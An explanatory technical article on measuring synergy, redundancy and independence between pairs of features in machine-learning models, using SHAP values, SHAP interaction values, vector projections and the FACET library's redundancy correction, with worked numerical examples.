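# Synergy, redundancy and independence between pairs of features in machine-learning models

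## Why one importance score per feature hides how features work together

Synergy, redundancy and independence describe how two features can contribute to a machine-learning model's predictions. A feature is an input variable, such as a house's latitude or a patient's age, and a model is a function that takes feature values and returns a prediction. Two features are synergistic to the extent that the pair contributes something neither contributes alone. They are redundant to the extent that one could replace the other, and independent to the extent that each one's contribution does not depend on the other.

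Commonly used models, such as neural networks and sums of hundreds of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to read synergy, redundancy or independence off them directly, so analysts summarise them with importance scores, usually one number per feature. Some scores explain a single prediction, while others describe a whole dataset. The most popular are Shapley values, which come from game theory. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states that individual Shapley values do not allow anyone to assess synergies or redundancies. A single number per feature hides two separate things, interaction and dependence.

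### Interaction and dependence

An interaction is a part of the model's function that cannot be written as a sum of functions of single features. The standard example, from *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues, 2021), is a model that predicts elevation above sea level from latitude and longitude. Latitude alone is a poor guide to elevation, since the parallel at 46° north crosses both the Alps and the Atlantic. If elevation were a sum of a latitude term and a longitude term, moving from 46° to 47° north would change it by the same amount at every longitude, which it doesn't. Both coordinates would get high importance scores, but so would two features that each added their own separate amount, so the scores don't show whether the features interact.

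*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction to the shapiq software package, gives another example, using house prices. It compares two otherwise similar Californian houses near the ocean, one close to San Francisco at $454,000 and one far from any major centre at $210,000. Neither latitude nor longitude alone accounts for the difference in price.

Dependence is a statistical relation between features in the data, regardless of how the model uses them. Distance in miles and distance in kilometres, another of Ittner and colleagues' examples, are perfectly dependent, while a child's age and height are partly dependent. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two distances, rescaled so that they are always equal. The models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ then give identical predictions for every trip in the data, but judging importance by their coefficients would give three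 different answers about which feature matters. If an analyst instead scores each distance by dropping it and refitting the model, accuracy does not change, so both features score zero, even if distance is the most useful information in the model.

Dependence and interaction can each occur without the other. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example of dependence without interaction. A student earns four exam points for doing the homework and four more for studying at least ten hours. Half the students do each, and 75% do both or neither. The two features don't interact, because homework adds four points regardless of study time. But students who did the homework average 4 + 0.75 × 4 = 7 points, and those who did not average 0.25 × 4 = 1. The gap is six points, two more than homework is worth, because students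 who did the homework are also more likely to have studied at least ten hours.

König and colleagues show both effects in real data using LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), which measures how much predictive power a model loses when it is refitted without a feature. In a dataset of 6,496 wines, citric acidity looked irrelevant to quality by this score, yet it was among the most predictive features by itself. It shared most of its contribution with volatile acidity. In Californian housing data, longitude and latitude had the highest scores, but mostly through interaction, so the scores overstated how much each predicted by itself.

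### Shapley values and SHAP values

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and a later paper for economists, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives the version that is easiest to calculate with. Let the players arrive in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player's value is the average amount by which the group's earnings rise when that player joins those already there. If $w(S)$ is what a group $S$ can earn, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, the value of player $i$ is

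$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. This is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: interchangeable players receive the same amount, a player who never adds anything receives nothing, the amounts add up to the total earnings, and each player's amount for two games played together is the sum of their amounts for the separate games.

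One of Shapley's examples contains both a synergy and a redundancy. One player owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove for nothing. Each player's value is the average amount they add across all orders of arrival. Whoever arrives second completes the pair, so each player's value is $1/2. If a second right-glove owner joins, the left-glove owner completes a pair unless they arrive first, so their value is $2/3. A right-glove owner adds $1 only by arriving after the left-glove owner and before the other right-glove owner. This happens in one of the six orders, so each right-glove owner's value is $1/6. That value is low because the two right gloves are redundant, and above zero because a right glove has synergy with the left one, but a reader couldn't infer either relationship from the number alone.

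Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to models under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. The players are now the features, and the earnings are the prediction. For an observation $x$, write $f_x(S)$ for the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is the Shapley value with $w(S) = f_x(S)$, and all the SHAP values together add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one:

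$$f(x) = f_x(\emptyset) + \sum_i \phi_i.$$

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the calculation has to fill in values for the absent features. Marginal filling takes these values from the data without regard to the features that are present, while conditional filling uses values that fit them. With $X$ a random observation and $\bar S$ the set of absent features, marginal filling sets $f_x(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, and conditional filling sets $f_x(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version and then approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to marginal filling. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used implementation for decision trees, default to marginal filling. Sarpong and Commey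 (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree in general only when features are independent, as they are in all the worked cases below.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a model that returns a risk of 80 for a person with both fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average prediction is 20. For someone with both symptoms, learning about the fever raises the expected prediction by 20 (from 20 to 40) if the cough is still unknown, and by 40 (from 40 to 80) if the cough is already known. The SHAP value of fever is the average of these two rises, 30, and by symmetry the cough also gets 30. When the researchers asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, the most common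 answer was an equal split.

The division is reasonable, but a second model with no interaction between the symptoms produces the same one. Its risk score starts at −40, and each symptom adds 60. The average prediction is again 20, the prediction for somebody with both symptoms is again 80, and the SHAP values are again 30 and 30. Yet a fever without a cough adds nothing to the risk score in the first model and adds 60 in the second.

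### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe this as the price of assigning a single number to each feature. The remedy, which the 2018 paper had already introduced, is to calculate a separate number for each pair. Write $\Delta_i(S)$ for the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ joins a set $S$ of features already known. The joint effect of $i$ and another feature $j$ is then

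$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = \Delta_i(S \cup \{j\}) - \Delta_i(S).$$

This is the effect of adding $i$ when $j$ is present, minus the effect of adding $i$ when $j$ is absent. Written out, it is the expected prediction with both features known, minus the two predictions with only one of them known, plus the prediction with neither. Swapping $i$ and $j$ therefore leaves it unchanged. The SHAP interaction value is a weighted average of the joint effect over all sets $S$ that contain neither feature, cut in half:

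$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{1}{n-1} \binom{n-2}{|S|}^{-1} \nabla_{ij}(S).$$

The weights inside the sum give every possible size of $S$ the same total weight. The ½ in front splits the joint effect equally between the two features, so $\phi_{ij} = \phi_{ji}$ and the whole effect is $\phi_{ij} + \phi_{ji}$. The main effect of a feature is what remains of its SHAP value after subtracting its share of every interaction:

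$$\phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi_{ij}.$$

The equal split is a natural convention, since the joint effect belongs to the pair and nothing in the function makes one feature more responsible for it than the other. Shapley's rule treats larger groups the same way. When analysts use it to divide the variance of a function of independent features, it splits the contribution of an interaction among $k$ features equally among all $k$, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) explains.

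Interaction values differ between the two medical models. In the first, the joint effect of fever and cough is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, so each symptom gets an interaction value of 10 and keeps a main effect of 20. In the second, the expected score when only one symptom is known is 50, so the joint effect is 80 − 50 − 50 + 20 = 0 and each symptom's main effect is the full 30. For the San Francisco house, the SHAP values were positive for both coordinates, but shapiq's split shows that longitude has a large contribution of its own, while latitude's comes entirely from its interaction with longitude.

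*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) sorts features by their role in a given prediction, for instance whether the other features amplify a feature's effect, make it unnecessary or switch it off. Across eight real datasets, in 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values, the two features fell into different categories. These figures depend on Oh's categories and thresholds, but they suggest that the medical example is not an isolated case.

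Oh also points out that interaction values can hide how features work together. Take two independent features that are 0 or 1 with equal chance. A model that returns 1 if either feature is 1 (logical OR), explained where both are 1, has a joint effect of 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4. A model that returns 1 only if both are 1 (logical AND), explained where the first is 1 and the second is 0, has a joint effect of 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4. The features substitute for each other in the OR model, while the second switches off the first in the AND model, so a negative interaction value is not a measure of redundancy.

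### A case worked by hand

The simplest function with both main effects and an interaction is

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With neither feature known, the expected prediction is 0, since every term averages to zero. With only $x_1$ known it is $x_1$, because $x_2$ averages to zero both alone and inside the product. Likewise it is $x_2$ when only $x_2$ is known. There are two orders in which to add the features. If $x_1$ comes first, it moves the expected prediction from 0 to $x_1$. If it comes second, it moves the prediction from $x_2$ to $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, a change of $x_1 + x_1x_2$. The average of the two changes is the SHAP value:

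$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2.$$

The joint effect is $(x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2) - x_1 - x_2 + 0 = x_1x_2$. Each feature gets half of it, so $\phi_{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$, and the main effect of $x_1$ is $x_1$.

For example, suppose each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives the required mean and variance. The four possible observations are then equally likely.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction $f$ | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ | Interaction value |
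|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In each row, the two SHAP values add up to the prediction because the average prediction is 0. The last three rows have the same prediction, but it is split between the two features in three different ways.

### From many observations to vectors

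SHAP values explain one prediction at a time. To describe the model as a whole, Ittner and colleagues treat a feature's SHAP values over all $m$ observations as a vector, with one entry per observation. In the table, the SHAP vector of $x_1$ is the fourth column, $\mathbf{p}_1 = (1.5, 0.5, -1.5, -0.5)$, and that of $x_2$ is $\mathbf{p}_2 = (1.5, -1.5, 0.5, -0.5)$. Their SHAP interaction vector is the last column, $\mathbf{p}_{12} = (0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$.

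Treating a list of values as a vector turns familiar statistics into geometry. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared entries, so for a list with mean zero it equals the variance times the number of observations. Here $\|\mathbf{p}_1\|^2 = 5$ over four observations, so the variance is 1.25. The main effect $x_1$ contributes 1 and the interaction term $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$ contributes 0.25. The two parts add without a cross term, as in Pythagoras's theorem, because their vectors are at right angles.

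When two vectors each have mean zero, the cosine of the angle between them is their correlation coefficient. To calculate the cosine, we add up the entry-by-entry products to get the inner product $\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b} \rangle$, then divide by both lengths. The correlation is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Projection corresponds to regression. The projection of $\mathbf{a}$ onto $\mathbf{b}$ is the multiple of $\mathbf{b}$ that lies closest to $\mathbf{a}$:

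$$\frac{\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b} \rangle}{\|\mathbf{b}\|^2}\,\mathbf{b}.$$

The fraction in front is the slope from a least-squares regression of $\mathbf{a}$ on $\mathbf{b}$ with no intercept. The remainder is perpendicular to $\mathbf{b}$, so the squared lengths of the two parts add up to that of $\mathbf{a}$. The projection's share of that total is the squared cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. This is $R^2$, the proportion of variance that the regression explains.

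For the two SHAP vectors in the table, the inner product is 2.25 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and the cosine is 1/5, an angle of about 78°. The projection of $\mathbf{p}_1$ onto $\mathbf{p}_2$ is $0.2\,\mathbf{p}_2$, with a squared length of 0.2 out of 5, or 4%. The vectors overlap because the equal split puts half of the same joint term in each, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and neither duplicates anything in the other. A small angle between two SHAP vectors is therefore weak evidence that the features duplicate each other. Ittner and colleagues separate out the part of a SHAP vector that follows the interaction vector before they look for duplication.

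With conditional filling, SHAP values and interaction values average to zero over the population, so the geometry matches the statistics exactly. With marginal filling and dependent features, interaction values can have a non-zero average. Ittner and colleagues use the uncentred correlation, which is the cosine computed without first subtracting the mean, so a constant offset counts as part of a vector's length.

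### The question for a pair of features

For any pair of features, these tools let us ask precisely how much of one feature's total contribution, over all observations, is joint, meaning it exists only in combination with the other feature, how much is shared, meaning the other feature could supply it instead, and how much is the feature's own.

An importance score can describe the model or the data, and the two descriptions can differ sharply even when both are correct. Suppose the model in the example of distances in miles and kilometres is $f = 2x_1$, which uses only the miles. A score that describes the model then gives miles all of the contribution. But the two features carry exactly the same information, so a score that describes the data has no reason to favour miles, which the model uses only because of how it was fitted. The choice of filling determines which description SHAP values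 give. With a mean distance of zero, marginal filling describes the model, giving $2x_1$ for miles and 0 for kilometres, while conditional filling describes the data, giving $x_1$ for each.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither kind of answer is right in general. A person refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model did with their application. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model and wants to find every gene that carries the signal. Definitions of synergy and redundancy also differ in whether they describe the model or the data. Ittner and colleagues split the SHAP vectors of a fitted model, whereas König and colleagues split the predictive power of the best possible predictor to learn about the process that generated the data.

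## Synergy as the part of a contribution that follows the joint effect

The SHAP interaction vector records half the joint effect of two features at every observation. To find how much of one feature's contribution is joint, Ittner and colleagues project its SHAP vector onto the interaction vector. They call the result the synergy vector of feature $i$ with respect to feature $j$:

$$\mathbf{s}_{ij} = \mathbf{p}_{ij}\,\frac{\langle \mathbf{p}_{ij}, \mathbf{p}_i \rangle}{\|\mathbf{p}_{ij}\|^2}.$$

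The remainder, $\mathbf{a}_{ij} = \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{s}_{ij}$, is the autonomy vector. It is the part of feature $i$'s contribution that does not follow the joint effect, and the method later divides it again into a redundant and an independent part. The two vectors are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to that of $\mathbf{p}_i$. The synergy value is the synergy vector's share of that total:

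$$S_{ij} = \left(\frac{\|\mathbf{s}_{ij}\|}{\|\mathbf{p}_i\|}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{\langle \mathbf{p}_{ij}, \mathbf{p}_i \rangle}{\|\mathbf{p}_{ij}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}_i\|}\right)^2.$$

This is the squared uncentred correlation between the two vectors. It ranges from 0, when the feature contributes autonomously, to 1, when its entire contribution follows the joint effect.

For the function $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with features of +1 or −1, the SHAP vector of $x_1$ is $(1.5, 0.5, -1.5, -0.5)$ and the interaction vector is $(0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$. Their inner product is 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1, and the interaction vector's squared length is also 1. The slope of the projection is therefore 1, so the synergy vector equals the interaction vector. Subtracting it from the SHAP vector leaves the autonomy vector $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which is $x_1$. The squared lengths of the synergy and autonomy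 vectors are 1 and 4, and the SHAP vector's is 5, so the synergy value is 1/5, or 20%.

That 20% is a share of squared length. The synergy vector has length 1 and the remainder has length 2, which don't sum to the SHAP vector's length of √5 ≈ 2.24. Measured by length, the synergy vector would be 45% of the SHAP vector. The 20% also doesn't describe individual predictions. Where both features are +1, the interaction supplies 0.5 of a SHAP value of 1.5, or a third. Where $x_1$ is +1 and $x_2$ is −1, it subtracts 0.5 from a main effect of 1.

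### The synergy value in terms of variances

For two independent features, the synergy value depends only on how much variance each part of the function has. Any such function splits into a constant, two main effects and an interaction:

$$f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2).$$

Here $f_0$ is the average prediction, $f_1$ is the expected prediction given $x_1$, minus $f_0$, and $f_2$ is the same for $x_2$. The interaction $f_{12}$ is what remains of the prediction after subtracting these three terms. Statisticians call this decomposition the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that SHAP values divide each term equally among the features involved. With two features, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}f_{12}$, and the SHAP interaction value is $\tfrac{1}{2}f_{12}$.

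Independence also puts the main effects and the interaction at right angles. Write $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_{12}$ for the variances of $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_{12}$. Per observation, the squared length of the SHAP vector is then $V_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}V_{12}$, and that of the interaction vector is $\tfrac{1}{4}V_{12}$. Their inner product is $\tfrac{1}{4}V_{12}$ as well, because the main effect drops out of it. The slope is again 1, and

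$$S_{12} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}V_{12}}{V_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}V_{12}} = \frac{V_{12}}{4V_1 + V_{12}}.$$

In the worked function all three variances are 1, which again gives 1/5. But the output variance is 3, so the interaction accounts for a third of it.

The gap arises because SHAP gives each feature half of the joint effect. Halving a vector quarters its squared length, so each feature's SHAP vector contains a quarter of the interaction's variance, and the two together contain half. The other half comes from the overlap between the two SHAP vectors. Their variances are 1.25 each, totalling 2.5, and the missing 0.5 is twice their covariance of 0.25.

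Applying Shapley's rule to the output variance avoids this, because the rule splits each interaction's variance equally among the features involved (*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance*, 2024). Each feature in the worked function then receives 1.5, of which 0.5, or a third, is interaction. The general share is $V_{12}/(2V_1 + V_{12})$, whereas the synergy value has a 4 in place of the 2.

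| Interaction variance relative to the main effect's ($V_{12}/V_1$) | Synergy value | Interaction's share when variance is divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 80% | 88.9% |

A synergy value of 50% therefore means that the interaction has four times the variance of the feature's main effect. Reading it as an even split between the two underestimates the interaction. For independent features, the variance ratio is $V_{12}/V_1 = 4S/(1-S)$, where $S$ is the synergy value.

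FACET, the open-source library in which the consultancy unit BCG X implements the method, also offers a measure that halving does not distort. According to the library's reference page, BCG X's *facet.inspection.base.ModelInspector*, its interaction matrix compares standard deviations. A standard deviation halves when the values halve, so in the worked function each half of the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.5, while each main effect has 1. The two halves add up to 1 out of a total of 3. This matches the interaction's share of the output variance only because the three terms are equally large.

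### The same formula on different data

The function $f = x_1x_2$ looks like pure synergy, since neither feature does anything without the other. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1 and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for their deviations from those means. Multiplying out gives

$$x_1x_2 = \mu_1\mu_2 + \mu_2z_1 + \mu_1z_2 + z_1z_2.$$

The main effect of $x_1$ is $\mu_2z_1$, with variance $\mu_2^2$, and the interaction $z_1z_2$ has variance 1. So $S_{12} = 1/(4\mu_2^2 + 1)$, which depends heavily on the mean $\mu_2$.

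| Mean of both features | Synergy value | Interaction's share of output variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.3% |

When both features have a mean of 3, their product behaves almost like a sum for most observations. At $x_1 = x_2 = 4$ the prediction is 16, of which 9 comes from the means, 3 from each feature's own deviation and only 1 from the two deviations together. When both means are 0, each feature is multiplied by another that is as often negative as positive, so knowing one feature alone does not help estimate the prediction. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) state in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that a product is a pure interaction only if its features are uncorrelated and have mean zero.

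The row for a mean of 1 has the same 20% as the worked function because the worked function is also a product of two quantities with mean 1, minus a constant: $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = (1 + x_1)(1 + x_2) - 1$. The left side has two main effects and an interaction, while the right side has no main effects, yet both give the same predictions. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use this ambiguity to argue that coefficients are a poor guide to interactions. They choose the decomposition that leaves the least variance to the interaction, which requires a data distribution. SHAP values for independent features use the same decomposition.

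Changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, has no effect on synergy if the model's formula is adjusted to match, because the predictions stay the same. Synergy does depend on which part of the function the observations cover. The earlier example model returns a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. If the symptoms are independent, the synergy value is 20% when each occurs in half the patients, 69% when each occurs in one patient in ten, and 2.7% on a ward where each occurs in nine patients in ten. When the symptoms are rare, a fever rarely raises the score, because few feverish patients also have a cough. On the ward, nearly everyone has a cough, so a fever almost always raises the score by 80 and looks like a separate effect.

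I think a low synergy value is therefore weak evidence that a model handles two features separately.

The synergy value also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish AND, where both features must be 1 for the output to be 1, from OR, where either is enough. In the earlier models of these functions, each main effect and the interaction has a variance of 1/16, so synergy is 20% in both. Lengerich, Tan and their co-authors point out that both functions consist of main effects plus the same exclusive-or pattern, and that the pattern has opposite signs in the two. Reversing the pattern's sign reverses it in both the SHAP vector and the interaction vector, which leaves their correlation, and so the synergy value, unchanged. Exclusive-or itself, which returns 1 when exactly one feature is 1, has no main effects, and its synergy is 100%.

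### Why synergy is asymmetric

The interaction vector is the same for both features, but their SHAP vectors can differ in length. For example, let $f = 3x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1. Then $V_1 = 9$ and $V_2 = V_{12} = 1$. Synergy is 1/(36 + 1) = 2.7% for $x_1$ and 1/(4 + 1) = 20% for $x_2$. Both features receive $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$ from the interaction, but this is a smaller part of $x_1$'s contribution than of $x_2$'s.

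The product of two features is a more extreme case. If $x_1$ has mean 0 and $x_2$ has mean 3, synergy is 2.7% for $x_1$ and 100% for $x_2$. On average $x_1$ is multiplied by 3, so it has a strong effect of its own. But $x_2$ is multiplied by $x_1$, which averages zero, so its whole contribution depends on the value of $x_1$.

BCG X's *Getting started with FACET* explains the asymmetry with a model that predicts cardiovascular health from age and gender. Age alone predicts better than gender alone, so adding age to gender improves the prediction more than adding gender to age, and gender has the higher synergy value. The guide says this is because age brings more information to the joint contribution. But when the features are independent, SHAP splits their joint effect equally, so the difference comes from what each feature contributes outside the joint effect.

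The guide's example is a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to predict diabetes progression. Low-density lipoproteins (LDL) had a synergy of 27% with another blood measurement, labelled LTG, while LTG's synergy with LDL was at most 1%. If these features were independent and the only two in the model, the closed form would imply that LTG's main effect had at least 37 times the variance of LDL's. The real model has ten features, several of them correlated, so this ratio is only a guide to how unequal the two main effects must be to produce such figures. FACET can also report synergy in absolute terms (as a portion of feature importance) or as one symmetrical figure per pair.

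### Correcting the interaction vector for redundancy

Everything so far has assumed that the features are independent. When they are dependent, a SHAP interaction vector can contain redundancy as well as interaction, and a model that only adds two features can appear synergistic.

Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Under conditional filling, someone who knows only $x_1$ expects $x_2$ to be $\rho x_1$, so the expected prediction is $(1 + \rho)x_1$. Likewise it is $(1 + \rho)x_2$ when only $x_2$ is known. The joint effect is

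$$(x_1 + x_2) - (1 + \rho)x_1 - (1 + \rho)x_2 + 0 = -\rho(x_1 + x_2).$$

It is not zero, although the function contains no interaction. Each feature alone already conveys part of what the other would add, and the joint effect subtracts this double counting. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(x_1 - x_2)$, and working out the squared correlation gives

$$S_{12} = \frac{1}{2 - \rho^2}.$$

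At a correlation of 0.9 the synergy value is 84%, and for identical features it is 100%. At a correlation of 0.1, where the joint effect is tiny, it is still just over 50%. Projection uses the direction of the interaction vector and ignores its length, so even a very short vector can claim half of the SHAP vector if it points the right way. (With marginal filling the joint effect of this model is exactly zero and the problem does not arise.)

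BCG X's *Release Notes* for FACET give this as the reason for a correction introduced in version 1.1.0: redundancy can inflate synergy, especially when two features are highly redundant. Before calculating synergy, the software makes each interaction vector orthogonal, meaning at right angles, to the main-effect vectors of both features. Ittner and colleagues include the same step. In symbols, the corrected vector is

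$$\mathbf{p}'_{12} = \mathbf{p}_{12} - \alpha\,\mathbf{p}_{11} - \beta\,\mathbf{p}_{22},$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen so that $\langle \mathbf{p}'_{12}, \mathbf{p}_{11} \rangle$ and $\langle \mathbf{p}'_{12}, \mathbf{p}_{22} \rangle$ are both zero. This is what remains after a least-squares regression of the interaction vector on the two main effects. For independent features it changes nothing, apart from chance correlations in a finite sample, because the vectors are already at right angles.

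In the additive example, the main effects are $(1 + \rho)x_1$ and $(1 + \rho)x_2$, and the interaction vector is a combination of the two, so the correction rightly reduces it to zero. But projection onto a zero vector is undefined, because the formula divides by the vector's squared length. The same problem arises without any correction when a model is additive and its features are independent. The sensible convention is to set synergy to 0 and count the whole SHAP vector as autonomy. Estimated interaction vectors are rarely exactly zero, so software may need a threshold below which it treats them as zero.

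Before the correction, a feature's main effect and interaction vectors add up to its SHAP vector, so they account exactly for its share of every prediction. The corrected vectors do not, so the corrected interaction vector can no longer serve as one term in a breakdown of a prediction. For example, if the two features in the additive example are identical, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1$, made up of a main effect of $2x_1$ and an interaction value of $-x_1$. After the correction, only the main effect remains, which is twice the SHAP value. Synergy and autonomy still add up to the SHAP vector, because autonomy is defined as the remainder.

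The correction also doesn't always remove all the redundancy. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) requires a pure interaction between dependent features to be orthogonal to every function of either feature alone. FACET checks only two such functions, the main effects. This is enough when the features are jointly normal and the model is a sum, but it can leave some redundancy when the relation between the features is curved. For example, let $x_1$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, let $x_2 = x_1^2 - 1 + e$, where $e$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 2, and let the model again be $f = x_1 + x_2$. With conditional filling, the uncorrected synergy values are 33% for $x_1$ and 20% for $x_2$. The correction lowers them to 8.3% and 5%, but both should be zero because the model has no interaction.

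## Redundancy and independence as what remains

Two features can each contribute autonomously, without following their joint effect, and still duplicate each other. To find the duplicated part, Ittner and colleagues project one feature's autonomy vector onto the other's. The result is the redundancy vector of feature $i$ with respect to feature $j$, and the remainder is the independence vector:

$$\mathbf{r}_{ij} = \mathbf{a}_{ji}\,\frac{\langle \mathbf{a}_{ji}, \mathbf{a}_{ij} \rangle}{\|\mathbf{a}_{ji}\|^2}, \qquad \mathbf{i}_{ij} = \mathbf{a}_{ij} - \mathbf{r}_{ij}.$$

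Like synergy, both values are shares of the SHAP vector's squared length:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}_{ij}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{p}_i\|^2}, \qquad I_{ij} = \frac{\|\mathbf{i}_{ij}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{p}_i\|^2}.$$

In the worked example $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, the autonomy vectors are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ for $x_1$ and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ for $x_2$. Their inner product is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so redundancy is zero. The contribution of $x_1$ is 20% synergy and 80% independence. The 4% overlap between the two SHAP vectors came entirely from the interaction, so it does not count as redundancy.

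The exam example contains redundancy. Doing the homework and studying for ten hours each add four points. Half the students do the homework, half study for ten hours, and 75% do both or neither. With marginal filling, each feature's SHAP value is +2 for students who did that activity and −2 for the rest. The features don't interact, so their SHAP vectors are also their autonomy vectors. The product of the two SHAP values is 4 for three quarters of the students and −4 for the others, an average of 2. Dividing by the average squared SHAP value, 4, gives a cosine of 1/2. For both features, redundancy is the square of this cosine, 25%, and independence is the remaining 75%.

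If feature $j$ contributes only through synergy, its autonomy vector is zero, so the projection onto it is undefined. The natural convention is to set the redundancy to 0.

### Why the three shares sum to 1

The shares sum to 1 because the three vectors are perpendicular to one another. The proof repeatedly uses the fact that subtracting a projection leaves a remainder perpendicular to the vector projected onto.

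1. The synergy vector $\mathbf{s}_{ij}$ is a multiple of the interaction vector $\mathbf{p}_{ij}$, and the remainder $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{p}_{ij}$.
2. For the same reason, $\mathbf{a}_{ji}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{p}_{ji}$. The two features have the same interaction vector, $\mathbf{p}_{ji} = \mathbf{p}_{ij}$, so $\mathbf{a}_{ji}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{p}_{ij}$ as well. The redundancy vector is a multiple of $\mathbf{a}_{ji}$, which makes it perpendicular to the synergy vector.
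3. The independence vector is $\mathbf{a}_{ij} - \mathbf{r}_{ij}$. Both terms are perpendicular to $\mathbf{p}_{ij}$, so their difference is too, and the independence vector is perpendicular to the synergy vector.
4. The independence vector is also what remains after projecting onto $\mathbf{a}_{ji}$, so it is perpendicular to $\mathbf{a}_{ji}$ and hence to the redundancy vector.

Pythagoras's theorem then gives $\|\mathbf{p}_i\|^2 = \|\mathbf{s}_{ij}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{r}_{ij}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{i}_{ij}\|^2$, and dividing by $\|\mathbf{p}_i\|^2$ gives $S_{ij} + R_{ij} + I_{ij} = 1$.

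Step 2 of the proof requires the two features' interaction vectors to point in the same direction. If they didn't, the redundancy vector could contain some synergy, and the shares might not sum to 1. The vectors can differ in length, so the proof still holds if one feature gets a third of the joint effect and the other gets two thirds. It also holds with FACET's correction, because the correction removes both main effects from a single vector that the two features then share.

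The proof uses no property of Shapley values. Any three lists of numbers substituted for $\mathbf{p}_i$, $\mathbf{p}_j$ and $\mathbf{p}_{ij}$ would produce shares that sum to 1, so the sum is not evidence that the shares measure synergy, redundancy and independence.

### When redundancy differs between the two directions

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two autonomy vectors. Projection multiplies a squared length by $\cos^2\theta$, and the autonomy vector's share of the SHAP vector is $1 - S_{ij}$, so

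$$R_{ij} = (1 - S_{ij})\cos^2\theta.$$

The angle is the same from either side. As long as neither feature's synergy is 100%, it follows that

$$\frac{R_{ij}}{1 - S_{ij}} = \frac{R_{ji}}{1 - S_{ji}}.$$

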